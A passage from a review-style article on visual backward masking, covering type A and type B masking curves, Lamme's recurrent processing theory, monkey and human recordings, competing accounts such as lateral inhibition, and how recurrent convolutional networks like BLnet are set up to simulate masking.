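# Backward masking and rapid image presentation in recurrent vision networks

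## Backward masking, recurrent processing and recurrent networks

Backward masking occurs when a briefly shown picture becomes harder to see because another picture follows it within a fraction of a second. Psychologists have studied the effect since at least the 1930s. Neuroscientists later used it to cut visual processing short. Since about 2012, modellers have looked for the same effect in artificial neural networks whose layers receive their own earlier activity as input.

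A single trial takes about a second. The observer looks at a small cross in the middle of a screen. A picture of a dog appears for 50 milliseconds (ms), the screen goes blank for 30 ms, and then a jumble of lines and patches appears in the same place for 200 ms. The observer presses one key for "animal" and another for "no animal". The dog is the target and the jumble is the mask. The stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA) is the time from the onset of the target to the onset of the mask, in this case 80 ms. To get a masking curve, an experimenter runs hundreds of these trials at different SOAs and plots the share of correct answers against SOA.

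The SOA runs from the onset of the target to the onset of the mask, so it differs from the blank gap between them. With a 50 ms target and an SOA of 20 ms, the two pictures share the screen for 30 ms. *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* (Silverstein, 2015) gives typical durations of 17 to 20 ms for the target and at least 50 ms for the mask; at SOAs between 20 and 60 ms, observers sometimes do not consciously perceive a target face at all. The odd-looking numbers in this literature arise because a monitor that redraws its picture 60 times a second can only change it every 16.7 ms.

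Masked and unmasked trials give the eye exactly the same input until the mask appears. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* (2021) starts from the inference that a mask arriving 80 ms after the target can interfere only if the brain is still processing the target. Masking remains strong when experimenters show the target to one eye and the mask to the other, as *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (2014) points out, so the two signals must be able to interfere with each other beyond the retina.

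### Two shapes of masking curve

In a type A curve, performance is worst at the shortest SOA and improves steadily as the mask comes later. A type B curve is U-shaped. Observers do well when target and mask appear together, badly when the mask lags by some tens of milliseconds, and well again when it lags by more. The U is inverted in plots that show the strength of masking instead of performance.

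Type A masking is easy to explain. A later mask gives the visual system more time to process the target alone, and at the shortest SOAs the two images may simply blend. Type B is more puzzling, because a delayed mask impairs perception of the target more than an immediate one. It is typical of metacontrast, in which the mask surrounds or flanks the target without covering it. Many researchers have taken the late dip as evidence against a purely feedforward account of vision, because the mask seems to interfere with the target even though processing of the target began first. *Spatial processing and visual backward masking* (2008) argues that the dip is much less puzzling if the brain smears signals over time and responds to them somewhat nonlinearly.

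*Border-ownership reversals determine the strength of metacontrast masking* (Dijksterhuis, Vreugdenhil and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced a type B curve. Observers saw a fixation cross for 300 ms, then two grey rectangles for 400 ms, and then a dark target bar inside each rectangle for 67 ms. Black bars flanking the targets appeared at an SOA of 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 150 ms and stayed for 200 ms. Observers judged which target bar was longer. Across the 15 people in the analysis, accuracy was high at the shortest and longest SOAs and dipped between about 30 and 100 ms; one person's accuracy fell to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the mask followed the target with no gap, so the SOA always equalled the target duration. That design could not reveal the shape of the curve, so the team fixed the target duration.

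Dijksterhuis and colleagues also tried a second mask, with extra black areas that made the grey strip between the flanking bars look like a capital I. People now saw the strip as an object, and the target's edges still belonged to the region where the target had been. This mask made the dip much shallower at SOAs of 50, 67 and 83 ms but had no effect at 0 or 17 ms. The two masks also differed in area, which may have contributed to the result, but a further experiment with nearly identical masks found a small effect in the same direction. Dijksterhuis and colleagues believe that a mask that takes over the target's edges disrupts recurrent processing of the target, but this is an interpretation, because their data are key presses.

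The shape of the curve changes easily and differs between observers. As a rough rule, a mask with no more energy (intensity times duration) than the target gives type B and a stronger one gives type A, according to Trußner, Albrecht and Mattler (2024) in *Metacontrast masking does not change with different display technologies*. They cite a case in which changing the mask's duration by 8 ms turned a type B curve almost completely into type A. But energy alone does not determine the shape. *Spatial processing and visual backward masking* describes experiments in which the curve was type B when a pair of short vertical lines, slightly offset, appeared for 20 ms with one flanking line on each side. With more flanking lines, the curve became type A or went flat. The mask with the most energy, six long lines on each side, produced the weakest masking.

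The two types can also appear in the same masking curve. When Dijksterhuis and colleagues asked people to judge the contrast of a checkerboard instead of the length of a bar, most showed a type A loss at the shortest SOAs, whichever mask followed, plus a separate dip between roughly 50 and 100 ms. Any attempt to reproduce a masking curve in a network therefore needs to specify which curve and which mask. A type A curve is easier to reproduce, and it provides weaker evidence about the mechanism.

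### The feedforward sweep and the signals that return

Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1. From there they travel through areas such as V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, where many cells respond selectively to objects or faces. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, analysed how soon cells in different areas respond to a new image. They drew on 48 studies, according to *Measuring unconscious cognition*, and found that activity reaches most cortical areas, including prefrontal and motor areas, within about 150 ms. This first pass from early areas to late ones is called the feedforward sweep.

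If the sweep covers that distance in that time, each area has only about 10 ms before it passes the signal on, which is roughly the interval between two spikes of an active cell. A cell that must pass the signal on with its next spike has hardly any time to respond to feedback from other cells. The front of the sweep should therefore be almost free of feedback, even though feedback connections are everywhere.

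Later signals travel through two kinds of recurrent connection. Lateral connections, which neuroscientists often call horizontal connections, link cells within the same area. Top-down connections run from a later area back to an earlier one, such as from V4 to V1. Through both, a cell's response can change after its first spikes and come to depend on the wider scene as well as the small patch of the image that the cell covers. Dijksterhuis and colleagues use an estimate of about 50 ms for signals from higher areas to arrive back in V1, and they link this delay to the SOAs at which masking is strongest. On that account, the mask's feedforward sweep enters V1 just as the returning signals about the target arrive.

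The feedforward sweep and feedback overlap in time. An area starts to send signals back as soon as activity reaches it, as *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) describes, so V2 is already influencing V1 while the sweep is still on its way to the temporal lobe. Latency can therefore separate feedforward from recurrent processing only roughly. Cells in inferior temporal cortex carry information about object identity within 150 ms, which many researchers attribute to the feedforward sweep. But Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that some of these signals come late enough for fast local recurrence to have contributed. They add that the pathway for object vision has about as many feedback connections as feedforward ones.

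### Recurrent processing theory

Victor Lamme of the University of Amsterdam is mainly responsible for the theory that ties these signals to awareness. He holds that a conscious percept arises when visual areas begin to exchange signals through recurrent connections, and that the feedforward sweep alone does not produce one, no matter how far it travels.

Lamme's (2006) case for recurrent processing, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, relies heavily on masking. To find out whether people saw something, experimenters have to ask them, and the answer depends on attention, memory and language as well as on seeing. Someone who doesn't mention a figure may have missed it, or may have seen it and forgotten. Lamme thinks that deep masking avoids this doubt. Observers with a d-prime of zero, meaning that they cannot tell target trials from trials without a target, can safely be counted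 as not having seen the target. Yet masked stimuli still activate V1, inferior temporal cortex, the frontal eye fields and even motor cortex, for about as long as the stimulus is on the screen. Later activity, which he attributes to feedback, is missing.

When people see something and can report it, visual areas exchange recurrent signals, and frontal and parietal cortex are involved. The rival global workspace theory emphasizes the frontal and parietal network, which makes information available to the rest of the brain. But masked stimuli also activate frontal cells, and people don't see them, so Lamme concludes that conscious vision depends on recurrence. A workspace theorist can reply that this frontal activity is too brief to be the sustained broadcast the theory requires. Lamme also argues that recurrent signalling supports learning because it keeps connected cells active at the same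 time, which is the condition for strengthening the synapses between them, whereas a passing feedforward sweep leaves no lasting trace.

In one experiment Lamme discusses, people watched a stream of letters while textured squares appeared in the background. Half of them said afterwards that they had noticed no squares, but recordings still showed recurrent interactions among their visual areas. Lamme is willing to say that these people consciously experienced the squares but could not report them, which goes further than masking alone could support. "We could even define consciousness as recurrent processing," he writes, though he adds that he is recommending an approach and not insisting that this definition is correct.

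The 2006 paper describes a progression from the feedforward sweep to recurrence confined to visual areas, and then to recurrence that includes frontal and parietal cortex and allows report. In later work Lamme also divides the sweep by how deep into the brain it reaches, making four stages of processing. These stages differ from the four levels in Lamme (2020), *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, which classify what observers can see and report: stimuli they cannot detect at all, stimuli they detect better than chance but say they did not see, stimuli they miss because their attention is elsewhere, and stimuli they see and attend to. Backward masking usually puts a target at the second of these levels, because a d-prime of exactly zero is hard to achieve.

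Lamme's 2020 paper also matches visual functions to each kind of signalling, which bears directly on what a simulation can test. The sweep extracts features such as orientation and colour, and it assigns categories, so a face-selective cell will signal "face" under masking or even anaesthesia. Perceptual organisation needs recurrence. Lamme uses the term to mean grouping the parts of a scene, separating figure from background, and binding a face's colour, shape and position to its category as a face.

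Recurrent signalling normally accompanies prolonged activity in high-level cells, and how long face cells stay active is a good predictor of whether people see a masked face. In 2006, Lamme left open whether seeing depends on the prolonged activity itself and feedback is just what usually sustains it. He proposed testing this by blocking feedback to V1 with magnetic stimulation while recording from the face cells. Networks are well suited to studying this question.

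The theory is still under discussion. Lamme presented it in 2022 at a public debate on four leading theories of consciousness, which Mudrik and colleagues (2025) describe. Kozuch judges in *A new low* that it has become less popular, although competing theories now have problems too. Some evidence goes against it. In the brain-stimulation study *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* (2020), conscious perception also depended on early activity in visual cortex. The researchers had expected only later interference to suppress it.

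### A recurrent convolutional network

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A convolutional network processes this grid with small filters, such as a three-by-three square of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products, and writes the sum into a new grid. It repeats this with the same weights across the whole image. The new grid, called a feature map, has high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. A layer contains many filters and so produces many feature maps, usually with negative values set to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to those maps. Many networks shrink the maps between layers, so that units in later layers cover more of the picture. After the last layer, a readout turns that layer's activity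 into a response such as "dog". A training procedure adjusts the weights over many thousands of labelled pictures until the responses are mostly right.

In a feedforward network, each unit turns its input into an output immediately, and the network keeps nothing from one image to the next. A mask shown after a target therefore has no effect on how the network classifies the target.

Recurrence changes that. In the scheme of Spoerer and colleagues, the network runs for a number of time steps, and at each one every layer computes a new state from up to three inputs. In simplified notation, with h(t, m) for the state of layer m at time step t:

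h(t, m) = f [ B · h(t, m−1) + L · h(t−1, m) + T · h(t−1, m+1) + b ]

B, L and T are sets of filters. B filters the current output of the layer below, L filters the layer's own state from the previous step (lateral recurrence), and T filters the state of the layer above from the previous step (top-down recurrence). The term b is a constant, and f sets negative values to zero. At the first step there is no earlier state, so the L and T terms are zero and the network computes what a feedforward network would. This step corresponds to the feedforward sweep. From the second step on, the result also depends on earlier states.

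A single unit with made-up weights shows how recurrence can make the amount of a target that outlasts a mask depend on when the mask arrives. The unit multiplies its input by 1, adds half of its previous state, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A target that supplies an input of 1 raises the unit's state to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. A mask then replaces the target and supplies an input of −0.6. If the mask comes after one step, the sum is −0.6 + 0.5, which is negative, so no trace of the target remains. If it comes after three steps, the sum is −0.6 + 0.875, so a trace of 0.275 survives. Without the recurrent term, the unit falls to zero in both cases.

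The comparison with the brain is loose in places. A time step has no fixed length in milliseconds. In the equation above, the bottom-up term uses the present step, so a new picture passes through all the layers in a single step, whereas in cortex each area adds about 10 ms. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) also point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* that real neurons respond slowly, because charges and transmitters take time to move, so even a purely feedforward network of biological neurons has a time course. A simulation of this slow response computes each neuron's next state from its present one, which gives every unit a connection to itself. The half-strength memory in the example could therefore represent either lateral recurrence or a single slow cell, and masking might need only a time course, without recurrent connections.

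Recurrent and feedforward networks are less distinct than they look, because a recurrent network can be unrolled into a deeper feedforward network by copying its layers once for every time step and stacking the copies. The unrolled network performs the same computation, with the same weights repeated at each level. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte still regard the recurrent version as the better model of a brain, since it reuses a small amount of tissue and can stop early on easy images or run longer on hard ones.

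### Two questions for a simulation

A simulation can test whether a network explains how people perform. Researchers have modelled masking on computers for almost as long as computers have been able to run such models, but Francis (2008), in *What should a quantitative model of masking look like*, found that these models had had little influence on the field because of fundamental shortcomings. The recurrent convolutional networks that came later have one clear advantage. They take images as input and give answers as output, so a modeller can test people and the network with the same targets and masks. Agreement on the position of a dip means little by itself, because a time step can stand for any number of milliseconds and a modeller can stretch the SOA axis until the curves line up. It would mean more if the network's curve changed from type B to type A under the same changes of mask that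 have this effect on people.

The other question is whether the simulation is evidence about awareness. Modellers mostly train these networks to categorise objects and score them on accuracy. In Lamme's account, categorisation happens in the feedforward sweep, without awareness, so a drop in a network's accuracy under masking is not a drop in the function that he links to conscious seeing. A stronger reading of the theory creates the opposite problem. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* (2016) states the general hypothesis that any system that feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones is conscious. A network with top-down connections would then count as conscious whether or not it was ever shown a mask, and the masking curve would be irrelevant. Kozuch gives a more guarded version, in which recurrence in visual cortex is enough only if certain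 background conditions hold. A masking curve does not measure whether a few layers of software could meet such conditions.

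## What a mask interrupts in the brain

Lamme's argument from masking assumes that a mask spares the target's feedforward sweep and disrupts only the recurrent signals that follow. For this to be true, the early part of a cell's response to the target must survive while the later part shrinks, and the later part must shrink because recurrent signals are missing. Showing that cells respond less to a masked target is therefore not enough. Most researchers who have recorded brain activity during masking agree that early responses survive better than late ones, but they disagree about why.

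### Figure-ground signals in monkeys

A V1 cell responds to a tiny patch of the image. Suppose the patch contains short lines that tilt to the right. The cell's first spikes depend only on those lines. Slightly later, the cell fires more if the patch belongs to a figure, such as a square of right-tilted lines on a left-tilted background, even though the patch looks the same either way. Neuroscientists call this difference figure-ground modulation. It lets them record from the same cell an early signal about local features and a later one about the layout of the scene.

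Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (2002), in *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques that used eye movements to report figures followed by a pattern mask. At the intervals that made the figure invisible, the figure-ground modulation disappeared completely, while the initial burst of spikes did not change. A mask that simply weakened V1 should have reduced both. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* reports that the monkeys' success followed the strength of the figure-ground modulation more closely than it followed the cells' ability to distinguish orientations.

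Other recordings fit this pattern. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* describes how metacontrast masks suppress V1 spikes from about 100 ms after the target but generally leave earlier ones intact, and how only the late activity correlates with reports of seeing the target. In *Population responses in V1 encodes stimulus visibility in backward masking*, Dennis, Edelman-Klapper and colleagues (2025) used a voltage-sensitive dye to record a whole population of V1 cells at once in monkeys. As the SOA got shorter, the monkeys judged the target's orientation less accurately and more slowly, and figure-ground modulation fell. The researchers suggest that the mask may reduce visibility by interfering with this modulation, but they also call the mechanism of masking poorly understood.

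These findings are evidence for feedback only if figure-ground modulation depends on signals from later areas. Lamme's group tested this in the 1990s by removing most of the visual cortex beyond V1 in a monkey, and the late responses in V1 shrank. Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, object that such a large lesion also damages the blood supply and much else, so the cause of the change is unclear. They also cite work by Rossi, Desimone and Ungerleider, who showed that small uncontrolled eye movements might have produced the figure-ground signals by shifting a cell's receptive field across the border of the figure.

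In *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*, Supèr and Romeo simulated a network of spiking neurons that separates figure from ground without feedback, using inhibition from the surrounding region. A mask suppresses the figure-ground signal in this network too. The disappearance of that signal is therefore weaker evidence for lost feedback than it first appears, although the simulation does not show that monkeys manage without feedback.

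### Recordings from people

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which show the timing of brain activity well but its location only roughly. Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007), in *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex*, recorded EEG while people tried to detect figures defined by texture. Visual areas beyond V1 responded early to the target even when people performed at chance. The later signals that researchers usually attribute to reentrant processing (feedback to earlier areas) were absent under masking. Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded that masking works "at least partly" by disrupting this feedback.

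A follow-up, *The spatiotemporal profile of cortical processing*, measured the timing of this activity. Feedforward activity that peaked at 121 ms was unrelated to what people perceived, but recurrent activity nearer the back of the head, which peaked at 160 ms, was related. Frontoparietal and occipital regions then became active in alternation, and each of these later stages correlated strongly with perception. The early start in visual cortex fits Lamme's theory, but frontal and parietal regions become active soon afterwards, so the recordings also fit workspace theory.

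Masking also affects the brain differently from inattention, even when both cause similar errors. In the attentional blink, people who have just picked out one item in a rapid stream often miss another that appears a fraction of a second later. Experimenters combined the blink with masking in a task where people had to say whether scattered fragments formed a surface. Both manipulations impaired people's decisions, and accuracy alone would not have shown how their effects on the brain differed. A classifier trained on the EEG detected the surface equally well with or without attention, but masking removed all evidence of the surface from the EEG while leaving feedforward processing intact.

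Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, used masking to study what recurrence normally adds. They assumed that an early mask removes much of the recurrent processing but spares the feedforward sweep.

The researchers showed 24 photographs of everyday objects for 17 ms each to 31 people during EEG and to 27 during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each photograph was followed by a blank gap of 17 or 600 ms and then a mask, a 200 ms sequence of textures made from other photographs. The SOA, the time from the start of the photograph to the start of the mask, was therefore about 34 or 617 ms. In the EEG experiment, people occasionally had to pick the object they had just seen from a pair. They were right 79% of the time with the early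 mask and 88% with the late one, so the early mask made recognition harder but did not prevent it.

The team trained classifiers to tell from a person's brain activity which of two objects the person had seen. They paired masks with objects at random, so a classifier could succeed only by using activity that depended on the target. With both masks, decoding accuracy in the EEG data rose above chance about 70 ms after the target appeared. Accuracy was higher with the late mask from 110 to 560 ms, and the difference was largest at 230 ms.

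A classifier trained on one masking condition did poorly on the other from 120 ms onwards. This suggests that the early mask changed the pattern of activity as well as weakening it. With the late mask, a classifier trained at one moment worked at a wider range of other moments. Xie and colleagues interpret this as recurrence making the representation last longer.

To find out what kind of information had changed, Xie and colleagues compared brain responses with those of AlexNet, a feedforward convolutional network with eight layers. For every pair of photographs, they measured how different the two responses were in a brain region and in each layer of the network. A region probably represents simple features if it matches an early layer and complex features if it matches a late one. The lateral occipital complex, a region that responds strongly to objects, matched layer 4 best under the early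 mask and layer 8 best under the late mask. Early visual cortex matched layer 2 best in both conditions. They conclude that recurrence shifts the object region from mid-level towards high-level features.

The shift in the best-matching layer was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the estimate for the early mask was imprecise, with a confidence interval from layer 4 to layer 8. A second network showed the same main pattern. The team could not tell whether recurrence adds new features or amplifies existing ones.

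Xie and colleagues describe it as a key assumption that the mask spares the feedforward sweep, and acknowledge that some researchers doubt this. They address one alternative, that the early mask only made the recordings noisier. Decoding within the early-mask condition remained robust, which would be surprising if noise explained the poor transfer between conditions. But their timing doesn't separate recurrence from other effects of the mask. Signals about the target took about 70 ms to appear in the EEG. The early mask began 34 ms after the target, so its signals should have appeared at about 104 ms, and the two conditions diverged at 110 ms. They could hardly have diverged sooner, whatever the mask did. If the mask had directly inhibited the cells responding to the target, the difference would have begun at the same time.

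### Shorter responses and lateral inhibition

Kovács, Vogels and Orban (1995) recorded from cells in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques while briefly showing them shapes, each followed by a mask. Neither monkeys nor people could tell the masked shapes apart, but most of the cells still responded more to some shapes than to others. So information about shape had travelled most of the way through the visual system, as Lamme's theory predicts. But the mask cut the response short, either by interrupting it or by replacing it with a response to the mask itself. Telling shapes apart reliably requires adding up a cell's spikes over time, and the mask left fewer spikes to add.

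The result complicates the idea that masking spares the feedforward sweep. The mask left the start of the response intact but shortened its duration, which alone could explain why observers failed. The response might be shorter because feedback was lost or because new feedforward input from the mask took over the same cells. Kovács and colleagues present their findings as support for the "interruption theory" of masking, which holds that the mask stops the processing of the target early. The theory does not require that processing to be recurrent.

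Macknik and Martinez-Conde make a stronger case against feedback. Many visual cells fire one burst when a stimulus appears and another, called the after-discharge, when it disappears. The researchers argue that backward masking suppresses the after-discharge through lateral inhibition, in which active cells suppress others in the same area.

Their main evidence comes from experiments that Macknik ran with Livingstone, in which 25 people judged the lengths of targets while the durations of targets and masks varied. The SOA that produced the strongest masking changed greatly with these durations. The stimulus termination asynchrony (STA), which is the time from the end of the target to the end of the mask, predicted it much better:

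STA = SOA + mask duration − target duration

Masking was always strongest at an STA of about 100 ms, give or take 20. In V1 of an anaesthetised monkey, a mask with this timing suppressed the after-discharge of both a 100 ms and a 500 ms target. Feedback triggered by the onset of the 500 ms target would have arrived long before that target's after-discharge. The timing of the after-discharge also shifted with the target's duration, so a later area responding only to the target's onset could have produced it only by predicting when the target would end. Macknik and Martinez-Conde think Lamme's group mistook after-discharges for feedback because it never varied target duration.

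They use the same argument against the two-channel theory that Breitmeyer and Ganz proposed in 1976. In the original version, signals about the mask travel through a fast channel and catch up with signals about the target in a slow one. Breitmeyer and Öğmen later revised the theory so that the slow signals are feedback, and the incoming sweep from the mask suppresses them. In both versions, the important interval is SOA.

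These results are strong evidence against the view that all late activity is feedback triggered by the target's onset. They do less to undermine the figure-ground findings. If two cells have identical patches in their receptive fields, one in the figure and one in the background, those patches also disappear at the same moment. An after-discharge driven only by the patch would be the same in both cells, so it cannot explain why one fires more than the other. Information from the rest of the scene must reach the cells through lateral or top-down connections. It is also hard to infer much about visibility from the 500 ms target, since only brief targets can be masked.

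Macknik and Martinez-Conde call their model feedforward because the inhibition does not reverberate, but such inhibition would count as lateral recurrence in a recurrent convolutional network. Rajaei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, class both lateral inhibition and interrupted feedback as disruptions of recurrent processing. A network with only lateral recurrence could therefore produce a masking curve that supports Macknik and Martinez-Conde's theory at least as well as Lamme's. The two mechanisms are also compatible, and Silverstein concluded from the simulation in *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* that both explanations may be partly right.

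Experiments on mice show that visual cortex plays a causal part in masking, but not which of its connections are responsible. In *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex*, Mihalas, Gale and colleagues (2021) trained mice to report the location of a briefly shown grating, and also tested people. Masks worked within about 50 ms of the grating's onset, and people reported that it was less visible as their accuracy fell. Silencing the mice's visual cortex with light impaired performance over a similar time course, though its effects were distinct from those of masking. Tiny Blue Dot's *The Necessity of Visual Cortex for Backward Masking in Mice* reports that silencing could also eliminate the effect of a mask. However, silencing visual cortex affects all of its feedforward, lateral and top-down connections.

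### Object substitution and the shape of the curve

Researchers have also tried to separate the accounts using behavioural evidence alone. In object-substitution masking, four small dots appear around the target at the same moment as the target and remain after it disappears. Observers often miss the target if their attention is spread over many items, even though the dots neither touch it nor appear after it.

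Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink proposed a reentrant model of this effect in 2000. *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking* (Crouzet, Overgaard and Busch, 2014) and *Delayed Reentrant Processing Impairs Visual Awareness* (Dux, Visser and colleagues, 2010) describe how it works. In this model, a rough representation of the target and its dots travels up to later areas and becomes a first guess about the scene. Feedback carries the guess back down, and the brain checks it against what early areas register now. If the target is still there, or if nothing has replaced it, the brain keeps the guess. If only the dots remain, the guess no longer fits, and the observer sees only dots. Spreading attention over many items is supposed to add rounds of checking, which makes the target more likely to be gone before checking ends.

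Francis and Hermens replied in 2002 that the evidence did not require feedback. Di Lollo and his colleagues had relied on the effects of mask duration and the number of items in the display, but older quantitative models with only feedforward mechanisms could reproduce both.

Francis and Cho then found that the models predict differently shaped masking curves. With a weak mask, the standard models of backward masking predict a type B (U-shaped) curve, while the reentrant model predicts strong masking only when target and mask appear together. Four-dot masks produced no U-shaped dip, consistent with the reentrant model. Põder later showed that a feedforward model with an attentional gate could explain why the number of items matters, but like the standard models, it could not reproduce the shape of the curve.

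Crouzet and colleagues think this rules out a purely feedforward explanation of object substitution. It does count against the feedforward models that Francis and Cho tested. But Macknik and Martinez-Conde suggest a different model, in which lateral inhibition in inferior temporal cortex could make whole objects compete, as edges do in V1. Their theory depends on when stimuli end, and the dots always outlast the target, so a test based on SOA does not address it directly. However, their suggestion is much less specific than the competing models, and they do not derive a curve from it.

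### The fastest eye movements

If a mask affects only later processing, responses that the brain starts early enough should be as accurate with a mask as without one. People need at least 250 ms to press the correct button, which is too slow to test this well, but they can start moving their eyes towards a target within 100 to 150 ms.

Crouzet and colleagues used these rapid eye movements, or saccades. Four observers, including Crouzet, saw an O and 15 Xs for 7 ms and had to look as quickly as possible towards the side with the O. Four dots surrounded the O, and four more surrounded an X on the opposite side. In the easiest condition, the dots disappeared with the letters. In the object-substitution condition, they stayed for another 300 ms. In a backward-masking condition, a pattern of lines replaced the O and the marked X for 300 ms. In the last condition, the letters were fainter and had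 no lasting mask. The team adjusted the contrast so that observers were right 82% of the time in the easiest condition and 60% in the others.

The team then tested whether each way of making the task harder affected fast and slow responses equally. For comparison, they took trials from the easiest condition and relabelled randomly chosen correct answers as errors until accuracy fell to the level of the harder conditions. This spread the errors evenly over all reaction times. Faint letters produced the same pattern, but the two masks reduced accuracy only for slower saccades. Masked saccades that began between about 125 and 200 ms after the letters appeared were as accurate as equally fast saccades without a mask.

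Even the fastest saccades may leave the mask enough time to act. The team estimates that signals need about 90 ms to reach the relevant visual areas and to start the eye movement, which leaves 35 to 70 ms of processing for these saccades. Others have found object-substitution masking with masks of only 45 ms. The small number of observers is a greater worry, although together they provided 36,040 usable trials. The earliest reaction time at which observers beat chance also did not differ significantly among the four conditions, so the finding depends on the comparison with the artificial data.

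Crouzet and colleagues interpret the result as strong support for the view that masks mostly disrupt reentrant processing. In *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, VanRullen (2008) had described a similar effect with natural scenes, in which a mask at an SOA of about 30 ms had almost no influence on the first 30 ms of correct responses. He explains this by the target's head start. If each stage passes signals on quickly, the mask stays 30 ms behind the target through the whole chain. This explanation of why fast responses survive doesn't require feedback, though VanRullen thinks awareness of the scene probably does.

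Lateral inhibition can also explain the fast saccades, if the onset burst triggers them before the mask suppresses the after-discharge. So the experiment doesn't show which late process the mask disrupts, but it does rule out the simple idea that a mask degrades the target equally at all times.

### An illusion that appears under masking

A mask can change how a target looks as well as make it harder to see. When a tilted line is surrounded by other lines, its orientation seems to shift away from theirs. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* reports that a mask can stop this shift from developing. In *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, Zhaoping (2026) reported that masking made people see the wrong orientation.

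In the flip tilt illusion, a black dot and a white dot appear on a grey background. People who see the pair out of the corner of their eye tend to perceive it as tilted at right angles to its true direction. The error probably begins in V1. A typical V1 cell responds to light in one strip of its patch of the visual field and to darkness in the strip beside it. The cell therefore responds when the white dot falls in the first strip and the black dot in the second, even though the line between the dots is perpendicular to the orientation the cell normally signals.

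People do not normally experience the illusion when they look straight at the dots. Zhaoping explains this with a theory about feedback. Only a fraction of the information in V1 reaches later areas, which use it to form a first guess and then query V1 for the details needed to check it. These queries mostly concern the centre of the visual field. Tracer injections in marmosets support this part of the theory, since feedback connections to V1 from areas involved in recognition are about ten times denser for the centre than for the periphery. If a mask replaces the dots before the query reaches V1, the query can return only information about the mask, so the illusion should appear in central vision.

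After practising on same-colour dot pairs, fifteen observers judged whether most of the pairs in a display tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. The display lasted between 10 and 100 ms, and a mask of densely packed black and white squares immediately replaced it, so the display's duration equalled the SOA (the time from display onset to mask onset). At 10 ms, observers scored about 60% with same-colour pairs but significantly below 50% with black-and-white pairs. At 100 ms, they were nearly perfect with both.

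Observers who score below 50% must have received a signal that favoured the wrong answer. A mask that only weakened the signal would push them towards guessing, which gives a score of 50%.

Results from displays that mixed the two kinds of pair gave further support. When the black-and-white pairs actually tilted the opposite way from the same-colour pairs, their misleading signals in V1 agreed with the signals from the same-colour pairs. At 10 and 20 ms, observers did better with these displays than with displays in which all pairs tilted the same way. Performance was equal at 30 ms, and at longer durations observers did better when all pairs tilted the same way.

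Zhaoping fitted the results with a model in which a feedforward signal F and a feedback signal R add up to determine accuracy. In simplified notation, with t for the duration of the display in milliseconds:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(F + R)))

F = a · (1 − e^(−t/16.6))

R = g · 5.97 · (1 − e^(−(t/T)²))

The constant a is 0.800 for same-colour pairs and −0.484 for black-and-white pairs, where the feedforward signal favours the wrong answer. The factor g stays near 0 until t reaches about 16.6 ms, then rises to 1. T is 35.4 ms for same-colour pairs and 90.2 ms for black-and-white pairs, because correcting a wrong guess should take longer than confirming a right one.

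For black-and-white pairs shown for 10 ms, F is about −0.22, R is almost zero, and accuracy is 45%. At 100 ms, F is −0.48, but R rises to 4.2 and accuracy reaches 98%. Zhaoping concludes that feedback dominates central vision for displays longer than about 20 ms, and that the common view of the first 150 ms of vision as mostly feedforward needs revision. However, the times measured here are display durations, not the times at which signals arrive in the brain.

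Zhaoping also fitted a feedforward model with the same number of parameters, which fit about four times worse. Its single signal for each kind of pair can grow but cannot change sign, so the model cannot explain how observers go from below chance to above it. The data do seem to require an early misleading signal and a later correct one, but the equations do not require R to be feedback. A slower feedforward pathway that carries the correct orientation would produce the same curve if the mask cut it off before it had finished. The experiment involved no brain recordings, and Zhaoping assumes that the mask acts on feedback. Silencing the feedback connections to V1 in an animal trained on the same displays would be a more direct test. If Zhaoping is right, the illusion should then appear in central vision without a mask.

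## Setting up the simulation

A modeller can leave the feedback connections to V1 out of a network, whereas silencing only those connections in an animal is very hard. But the modeller also has to make decisions that an experimenter working with animals does not, such as what a unit receives when the screen is blank, how long a time step lasts and when to read out the answer. Some of these decisions can produce or hide masking regardless of what the recurrent connections do.

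### Lateral, top-down or attractor connections

Much of the work on masking and fast image streams uses lateral recurrence alone and starts from one network, BLnet (BL stands for "bottom-up" and "lateral"). Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, trained it to name the object in a photograph. BLnet has seven convolutional layers and takes 128-by-128-pixel images. Its first layer has 96 seven-by-seven filters, and its last has 2,048 one-by-one filters. Between layers, the network halves the width and height of its feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two square. In the earlier equation for a recurrent layer, BLnet has the bottom-up filters B and the lateral filters L but no T.

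During training, each photograph stays on for eight steps and BLnet gives an answer at every step. Training reduces the average error over all eight answers, so the network learns to answer early as well as late.

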